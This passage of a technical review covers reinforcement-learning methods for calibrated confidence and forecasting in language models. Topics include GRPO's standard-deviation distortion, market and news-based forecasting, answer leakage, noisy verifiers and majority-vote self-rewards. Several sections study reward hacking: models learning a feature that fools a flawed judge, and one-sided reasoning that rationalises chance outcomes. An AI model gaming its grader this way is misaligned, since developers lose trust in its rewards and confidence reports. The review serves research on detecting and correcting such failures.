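$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}.$$

If the true probability of an event is 0.7, and the standard deviation is 0.1 when the event happens and 0.3 when it doesn't, dividing each outcome's probability by its standard deviation gives 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1. The model therefore trains toward 7/(7 + 1), or 0.875.

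The standard deviations differ because proper scores steeply penalize confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Under the logarithmic score, raising a forecast from 70% to 75% gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.18 if it doesn't. Rewards for forecasts near 70% therefore vary more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalties that should discourage overconfidence.

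This creates a feedback loop. For forecasts clustered tightly around $q$, the ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about $q/(1-q)$, so the distorted target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the current forecasts' odds. If the true probability is 70% and forecasts are near 70%, the target's odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, or a probability of 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target moves to 93%, and then to 97%. Every smooth proper score has the same ratio, so switching from the logarithmic score to the Brier score would not help.

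Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on artificial data. They created 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. A minimal model chose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category, with the logarithmic score as its reward. GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1% in every category with a true rate below 50% and to 99% in every category above it.

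The other experiment used real laboratory results. Biologists had used CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes, and the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B had to predict whether each intervention would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test covered interventions the model had not seen in training. The table compares GRPO with three alternatives, including RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other replies from each reply's reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

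| Algorithm | Artificial data: ECE, AUROC, accuracy | CRISPR experiments: ECE, AUROC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239, 0.75, 75% | 0.292, 0.69, 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002, 0.82, 75% | 0.036, 0.72, 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002, 0.82, 75% | 0.040, 0.72, 68% |
| PPO | 0.005, 0.82, 75% | 0.038, 0.72, 67% |

Accuracy was almost the same in every row because the distortion pushes forecasts toward the likelier outcome, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the GRPO model late in training, even though its reward on validation questions had begun to fall early. The CRISPR result may therefore exaggerate how overconfident a carefully monitored model would become.

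*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drift with real events. After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, after reasoning only that this was extremely unlikely. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were in those two ranges. However, that model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so the researchers penalized such text when they trained on more data.

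### Events with more than two outcomes

The distortion takes more forms when an event has several possible outcomes, such as an election with five candidates. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the general formula. If outcome $k$ has true probability $q_k$ and the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, the model trains toward

$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j},$$

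ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal.

Here the model can become underconfident instead of overconfident. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Dividing each probability by its standard deviation gives 1.67, 1.5 and 1.33, which normalize to target probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The model would then learn to give the most likely outcome a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.5. Other standard deviations could give a less likely outcome the highest target probability.

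In practice, Ye and colleagues observed overconfidence. They trained the same model with and without dividing by the standard deviation, using the Brier score in one pair of runs and the logarithmic score in another. The division worsened both scores in both pairs but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. It mainly harmed calibration rather than the model's ability to distinguish likely from unlikely outcomes. Together with the CRISPR experiment, this is strong evidence against using the division when training forecasters.

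### Training on resolved market questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on events. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. Rewarding calibration alone is safer here than in question answering, because the model doesn't control the event and so can't make its forecast come true by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

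A second set of runs added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The test set had 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last outcome used in training. ReMax is an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from the reward instead of dividing. Its row in the table shows the combined forecast from seven samples.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
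| ReMax, seven samples combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both measures, and the ReMax forecasts had a significantly better Brier score than those of o1, a much larger model. The market price remained far more accurate than either model, but the ReMax forecasts contained some information that the price lacked. In a simulation that bet one share on every test question, they earned a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, and almost all of it came from questions where the market was most uncertain.

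In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that market questions have two drawbacks as training data. There are few of them because people write them by hand, and most have yes/no answers, which a model can often get right despite poor reasoning. Chandak and colleagues instead had language models use news articles to write questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The models generated 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. About 52,000 questions remained after automated checks for clarity and leaked answers.

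Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model that gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. They compared three rewards: correctness alone, the RLCR reward, and the RLCR reward with an extra point for a right answer. Correctness alone led to poor calibration. With the RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the extra point reduced this to about 4% and made the model more accurate, while the Brier score stayed similar.

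The difference arises because RLCR gives models little incentive to guess on hard questions. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected RLCR reward of 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". With the extra point for a correct answer, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.0525. The modified reward still passes Tan and colleagues' test.

The final training also included 2,000 yes/no questions. Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets they had not used in training. The model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times its size. Training also improved its calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are unrelated to forecasting. A general drop in confidence could explain much of that improvement, because most models are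 overconfident on such questions.

### Learning from events as they happen

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening, their system generated 500 yes/no questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The models searched the web and gave a probability for each question. The system stored the whole process, looked up the outcomes the following evening, computed the negative Brier score and updated the models.

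Han and colleagues ran this loop for eight days with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improved over time. The experiment shows that models can learn from delayed outcomes, but the delay was only one day. With a delay of six months, developers would update a model using forecasts from a much older version of it.

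Even with next-day questions, the system could not retrieve an outcome on schedule for an average of 35.65% of them, and it discarded those questions. This wastes data and could bias the forecasts. Suppose 50 of 100 possible events happen and news sources report all 50 promptly, but 25 of the 50 non-events are still unconfirmed at the deadline. The model would then learn from 75 outcomes, 67% of them positive, when the true rate was 50%. Postponed events may cause a similar bias. Han and colleagues suggest finding ways to use outcomes that arrive later.

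### Scoring several forecasts against one outcome

Developers can also get more training from each event by asking for forecasts on several dates. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance in January, 70% in February and 90% in March, and the event happens in April. The Brier penalties are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. The January forecast may still have been the best one possible at the time, despite its larger penalty. Because the Brier score is proper, the expected penalty on each date is lowest when the model reports the event's probability given the information available then, so the model learns to forecast from early evidence as well as late evidence.

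Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, works this way. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events with 3,965 combinations of event and date. On each date, the model searched an archive of news published up to then, read articles, ran calculations if needed and gave a probability for every possible outcome. The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for invalid formats. They used GRPO without the division.

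The tests covered events from March to May 2026. Forecast-Dojo consists of market events with several forecast dates, while FutureX is a separate benchmark of forecasting questions. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it is not comparable with Turtel and colleagues' figures.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy, Brier score | FutureX: accuracy, Brier score |
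|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9%, 0.771 | 30.6%, 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6%, 0.731 | 51.3%, 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's training method | 42.8%, 0.765 | 52.6%, 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2%, 0.668 | 53.2%, 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5%, 0.626 | 57.9%, 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 50.0%, 0.624 | 58.9%, 0.497 |

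Training on several dates per event reduced the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event reduced it to 0.668. The advantage over single-date training was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the market closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions learned from the same 1,028 outcomes, so the extra dates made the evidence more varied without adding independent outcomes.

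OpenForecaster's method worsened the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo but helped on FutureX. Ye and colleagues attribute the worse score to training on preselected articles, which does not teach the model to search. The trained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

Training made AlphaBet better at both finding and judging evidence. To measure the two effects separately, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and had several models forecast from each set. The trained model's articles improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

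The model still did worse than the market. On average, by the logarithmic score, it assigned the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market did.

### Repeated training and one-sided reasoning

Even without the division, a model can become overconfident if it trains on the same event several times, because it may recognize the event and learn its outcome. If an event had a 70% chance and happened, the best forecast for that training example is then 100%. Turtel and colleagues reported severe overfitting when they reused questions, so they went through the data only once, in chronological order. Lee and colleagues also warn that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

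Reusing data isn't always harmful, though. Bereket and Leskovec trained on the CRISPR data for up to 16 passes, and the algorithms without the division remained well calibrated on new interventions. They used the reward on separate validation data to decide when to stop, which probably helped.

A noisy outcome can also damage the reasoning before the forecast, because GRPO reinforces the whole reply. Suppose a football team has a 70% chance of winning, and one of the model's replies ignores the opponent's strengths and forecasts 95%. If the team wins, that reply scores better than a balanced reply that forecasts 70%, so the model learns to make one-sided arguments that rationalize the outcome that happened to occur. Over many games, the larger penalties after losses should correct this, but each update uses only a small sample.

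Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found this kind of damage when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during National Football League games. They made two changes, one of which was to replace the result of the single game with the share of past games that teams in the same situation had won. If teams won 70 of 100 such games, the target is 70% whatever happens in the current game. This target is far less noisy than a single result.

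The other change was to keep the training signal away from the reasoning. In one version, the model gave a probability without reasoning first. In another, it reasoned as usual, but a gradient mask blocked updates from the reasoning tokens, so the reward acted only on the forecast tokens. DCPO and *Rewarding Doubt* similarly apply a confidence reward only to the confidence. With the mask, the forecast still followed from the reasoning, whereas ordinary training corrupted that reasoning.

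Singh and colleagues report that the version without reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without such training. Its Brier score was the same as those of the leading model and a simple table of past win rates. The trained model had therefore learned the table but had not improved on it. The method also needs many comparable situations, which are available in football but not in presidential elections.

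For rare events, Lee and colleagues suggest using market prices as targets. A single outcome of 0% or 100% is far from a true probability of 70%, while a market price of 65% or 75% is close. With enough similar events, the average of the outcomes becomes more reliable than a price with a consistent error. If the market is always 10 points too high on events with a true probability of 70%, this happens after about 21 events. A model trained only on prices would also have difficulty outperforming the market, so Lee and colleagues recommend combining prices with outcomes. They describe one earlier method that accepted any forecast between the market price and a value 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

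### Leaked answers

Training on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but the model may see the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between feature leakage, where the evidence includes information from after the forecast date, and parametric leakage, where the outcome appeared in the model's pretraining text.

Leaked answers inflate test results, and in training they can also make a model overconfident. Suppose 30 of 100 training questions contain clues that reveal their answers, and the model gets all 30 right, plus 40% of the other 70. Its overall accuracy is 58%. If it learns to state 58% confidence on average, it will be 18 points overconfident on real forecasts, where nothing reveals the answer and its accuracy is still 40%.

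Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on questions without removing the leaks made forecasts worse. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all their filters produced better results than training on 30,000 that had only been edited to remove leaks.

News searches can also leak answers, because publishers update old articles without changing the date. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly archives and excluded articles from the month before the outcome. Turtel and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3, check the test questions for news that should not have been available yet.

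The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. A question such as "Will the company announce a merger by December?" can resolve as "yes" in March, but it can't resolve as "no" until December. A dataset of resolved questions assembled in June will therefore include questions like this only if the answer was yes. Turtel and colleagues limited their test set to questions whose original closing dates had already passed.

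FutureWorld avoids most of these problems, since nobody knows the outcomes when the models make their forecasts. However, its models could look up prices on prediction markets. A model that copies an accurate price gets a good score without learning to weigh the evidence itself.

### Comparison with skilled human forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as teams of skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. In the latest one, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

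| Season | AI team's score against the professionals (0 means equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Choosing the right systems also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

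Results on ForecastBench, another regularly updated benchmark, are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

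The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus contests don't have this weakness, because professionals take part each season.

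The market questions on ForecastBench come with the current market price, which makes copying it a strong strategy. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters as of August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price. None of them, including Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

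These contests compare whole systems, which often combine several models, news searches and later corrections to the probabilities, so they don't show how much training on outcomes contributed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, describes a system that adjusts its forecasts statistically to counter biases in language models. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets. Combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone.

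## Training on feedback that is wrong, scarce or produced by the model itself

The recorded result of a football game is almost always right, even though the game is partly luck. Many of the graders used in training are less reliable. Some mark correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct, and some have no reference answer to compare with. A proper scoring rule can't correct these errors, because it rewards a model for predicting the grader's verdict. A model that optimizes the rule perfectly is therefore calibrated to the grader's verdicts, and its confidence can be wrong where the grader is wrong.

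### Calibration to an unreliable grader

A short derivation gives the size of the error. It extends the earlier formula for random grading errors, which used a single error rate, to a grader that passes a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and fails a fraction $b$ of right ones. The errors are again random, so the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then passes with probability

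$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

Under any strictly proper rule that compares the stated confidence $q$ with the verdict, the best report is therefore $q = p'$.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and collected rates that can be used in this formula. Two of the three verifiers below come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns are calculated from the formula, not measured.

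| Verifier | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Best report when the truth is 30% | Best report when the truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 27% | 81% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 49% | 79% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 20% | 55% |

With the language model as verifier, the best confidence to report is $0.336 + 0.502p$. An answer that is certainly wrong gets 34% confidence, and one that is certainly right gets 84%. The trained model would be overconfident when its true chance of being right is below 67% and underconfident above that. A developer who measured ECE with the same verifier would not detect this miscalibration, because the model's confidence matches the verifier's verdicts. Answers more likely to be right would still get higher confidence unless $a + b$ exceeded 1,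 which would reverse the order.

If the two rates are known, the formula can be inverted:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

A stated 49% then becomes 30% again. The correction can also go into the training reward. Because $y^2 = y$ when $y$ is 0 or 1, the RLCR reward $y-(q-y)^2$ simplifies to $2qy - q^2$, which is linear in $y$. Replacing $y$ with $(\text{verdict}-a)/(1-a-b)$ therefore gives the same expected reward as a perfect grader would. For the language-model verifier, a pass then counts as 1.32 and a fail as −0.67. This makes the reward noisier, and at 90% confidence the difference in reward between a pass and a fail grows from 1.8 to 3.6.

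Researchers have tested the idea on classifiers, but apparently not on language models trained with a confidence reward. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that, under simple kinds of label noise, a strictly proper loss preserves a classifier's accuracy but does not recover the true probabilities. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive the same formula and use its inverse to recalibrate existing classifiers. They gave each example labels from two to four simulated annotators who made random errors, then measured ECE against the original labels.

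| Dataset | ECE before recalibration | After fitting to the noisy labels | After fitting to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

These figures are for a method that replaces each group of similar confidences with the group's average label. Fitting to the noisy labels made true calibration worse on three datasets and left it about the same on the fourth. The correction didn't always work. When Hanada and Futami fitted only a temperature, the corrected version still raised ECE on MEPS to 0.121.

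Another experiment used photographs labeled by real people. Recalibrating to the average human label reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 0.028 to 0.005, but increased it against the reference labels. Correcting for the annotators' error rates reversed both changes.

Hanada and Futami estimated the error rates without knowing the true labels, by comparing how often annotators agreed. Their method needs at least three informative annotators, or two and a way to split the examples into groups with different shares of positives. The annotators' errors must also be independent. Language models used as judges don't fit that assumption well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

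*LWCal* (2026) avoids estimating error rates by giving less weight to labels that contradict the classifier's own score. This improved ECE at moderate noise levels across nine tasks. But if the classifier is confidently wrong, the method discounts the labels that would correct it.

### How real verifiers err

Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, such checkers almost never accepted a wrong mathematical answer, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct.

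Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected correct programs. Tests written by language models can also be too strict. In one audit of such tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

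Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, though AceMath-7B-RM is a clear exception. Some reference answers are also wrong, including about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

Most of these errors are not random, which limits the formula. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their format will reject that format every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

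Suppose every answer has a 90% chance of being right, and the checker rejects one answer in ten because of its format. A model that learns this pattern will state 0% confidence for answers in that format and 90% for the rest. Correcting with the average error rate ($a = 0$, $b = 0.1$) leaves the 0% unchanged and raises the 90% to 100%, when both should be 90%.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest questions, compared with 0.6% of right answers to the easiest. Error rates measured before training may therefore be useless for correcting the model's confidence afterward.

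### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Verifier errors also affect which answers the model learns to give. Under random errors, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference, $1-a-b$, is often called $J$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so $J$ sets the strength of the learning signal. For the language-model verifier, $J$ is 0.50, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, right answers have about half the advantage they would have with an error-free verifier.

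Rad, Filom and colleagues modeled this process mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model predicts that noise only slows learning when $J$ is positive, stops it when $J$ is zero and reverses it when $J$ is negative. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions, which makes $J$ zero, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing.

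In practice, random errors can do lasting damage. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models trained on grade-school mathematics and found that sampling many more answers per question did not close the resulting gap in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi suggest that a limited training budget and a penalty for drifting from the original model can turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss of accuracy.

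A judge's errors are more dangerous when the model can trigger them. Suppose a judge passes any answer with some irrelevant feature. If two of eight sampled answers are right and one wrong answer has the feature, GRPO reinforces all three equally. The feature can spread quickly because it works on every question, whereas each question needs its own correct solution. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, one such flaw reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. The model never learned to use a third flaw, which worked only half the time.

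Whether the model discovers a flaw in the verifier matters more than how often the verifier errs at the start, because training cannot reinforce exploiting a flaw that the model never triggers by chance. This explains why tests that pass some incorrect programs can be fairly harmless. In an 800-step run, the original MBPP tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems didn't suffer and the share of wrongly passed programs didn't grow.

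A proper scoring rule would not reveal a collapse in accuracy. If every answer passes because of the flaw, the model scores best by reporting 100% confidence. It would then appear perfectly calibrated when measured against the grader's verdicts, even if fewer than 1% of its answers were right. This follows from the scoring rule; the experiments measured accuracy, not confidence.

Gupta and Joshi report that correcting for known error rates, as in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, improved accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 points. But nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a model can exploit. For such errors, developers have instead retrained judges on discovered flaws, repaired tests, or used a trusted verifier for some training steps. In one experiment, preventing collapse required a trusted check at every second step, and the model still kept producing the feature that triggered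 the error.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, but others call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi trace most of the disagreement to the type of noise. The studies that found noise tolerable reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang, who found it destructive, replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers.

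Unlike random reversals, a reference answer taken from the model's own mistakes consistently favors a particular mistake, since the model produces that answer often and earns a reward each time. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Correcting for the error rate failed even when the true rate was used, because the errors depended on the question.

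Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gain to the training algorithm or to the model's strength. Until this is settled, a Qwen model's success with noisy rewards on MATH-500 is weak evidence about other models and tasks.

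### Scarce examples and corrupted labels

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Each model trained on 8 to 2,048 questions that it could solve sometimes but not always. The table shows the results for only eight mathematics problems, with gains in percentage points up to the step at which the training reward leveled off.

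| Model | Steps until the reward leveled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama mastered the eight problems fastest but learned the least from them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it largely memorized the answers. They had another language model judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. In mathematics, the reasoning in Llama's correct solutions did so much less often. Llama's solutions were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the result.

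They then corrupted the labels by replacing right answers with the model's most frequent wrong one, much as Zhu and Kang had done. With up to 30% of labels corrupted, accuracy stayed close to that of training on clean labels in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science at 70% corruption, but Llama got worse on those subjects at 50% and above, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which suggests that it memorized wrong answers as easily as right ones.

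The difference comes more from earlier training than from anything inherent in the two families. Qwen2.5-Math had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and Qwen models did poorly on graph puzzles, which are rare in training text. To test this explanation, Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then learn from eight examples, from labels that were 70% wrong, and from majority votes. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not give it this ability.

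Rahman and colleagues' results concern accuracy, but memorization would also affect calibration. Once a model answers all eight training problems correctly, a confidence reward has no more mistakes to penalize. The model then scores best by reporting 100% confidence on those problems, and nothing in the training data indicates how often it is wrong on others. If it is equally confident on new problems and gets half of them right, it is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Memorizing incorrect labels would have the same effect.

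### Rewards from the model's own answers

When no reference answers exist, developers can compute the reward from the model's own output. In majority-vote training, the model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Self-certainty training rewards the model for concentrating its probability on few tokens. Both rewards measure confidence, so training raises confidence directly.

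He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove what happens under a majority-vote reward. If a model gives its most common answer with probability $m$, and the penalty for drifting has strength $\beta$, the optimal update raises that probability to

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 40% becomes 64%, then 83%, 93% and 97%. Real updates move the probability only part of the way each time, but it still converges to 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote. The formula doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. A correctness reward also sharpens a model's answers, but it can favor a right answer that most samples miss.

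In the limit, all samples agree on every question, so their agreement is useless as a measure of confidence. ECE then equals the share of questions on which the consensus is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on 25.9% of MATH-500 and 73.3% of the 2024 AIME. If training made every sample match those majority answers, ECE would be 0.26 and 0.73. These ECE values are calculations, since He and colleagues tracked accuracy and the spread of the model's probabilities, not ECE.

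Taking more samples doesn't correct a majority vote when the model usually gives the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this cause of a wrong vote from bad luck in sampling. If a question has two candidate answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, then by the paper's bound the vote is wrong at least 72% of the time with 64 samples and at least 99% of the time with 256.

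He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers worked as well as using correct labels. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Careful tuning only delayed this, and training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps under the most stable settings. Other self-generated rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition.

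They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for certainty. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Training on very small sets was safer overall because it changed the model less.

Average accuracy can hide such damage, because a model can give right answers more consistently on some problems while it stops finding them at all on others. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined problems individually. Taken together, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for just 0.7%, although their average accuracy held steady or improved.

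### Why majority votes often work

Despite this, training on majority votes often recovers much of the benefit of correct labels, partly because a wrong label still produces many correct rewards. If a model gives one wrong answer twice and six other wrong answers once each, the majority label is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are correctly zero. At the start of one training run, 92% of rewards were correct even though only 37% of majority labels were.

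Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why a single wrong label does little harm. Each update sums the gradients from a whole batch (256 questions in their experiments), and a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels matter only if the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

Their measurements suggest that these errors mostly cancel out. If 256 gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 16. On questions where the majority was right, gradients from correct labels had a small shared direction, with an average cosine of 0.022, so the sum of 256 of them has a length of about 41. With ten times as many questions, the two lengths would be about 51 and 383, so the shared signal increasingly outweighs the errors. On five models, the expected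 majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within the margin of error.

Wilson and colleagues introduced artificial errors into rewards and found that the effect depended on the pattern of the errors. When they reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the correct direction. When they instead chose the same share by a rule based on answer length, the update's cosine similarity to the correct one fell to 0.29. Rewards that favored confident answers on every question also turned the update away from the correct direction, but only slightly. Raters create this kind of bias if they prefer confident wording, and larger batches can't remove it.

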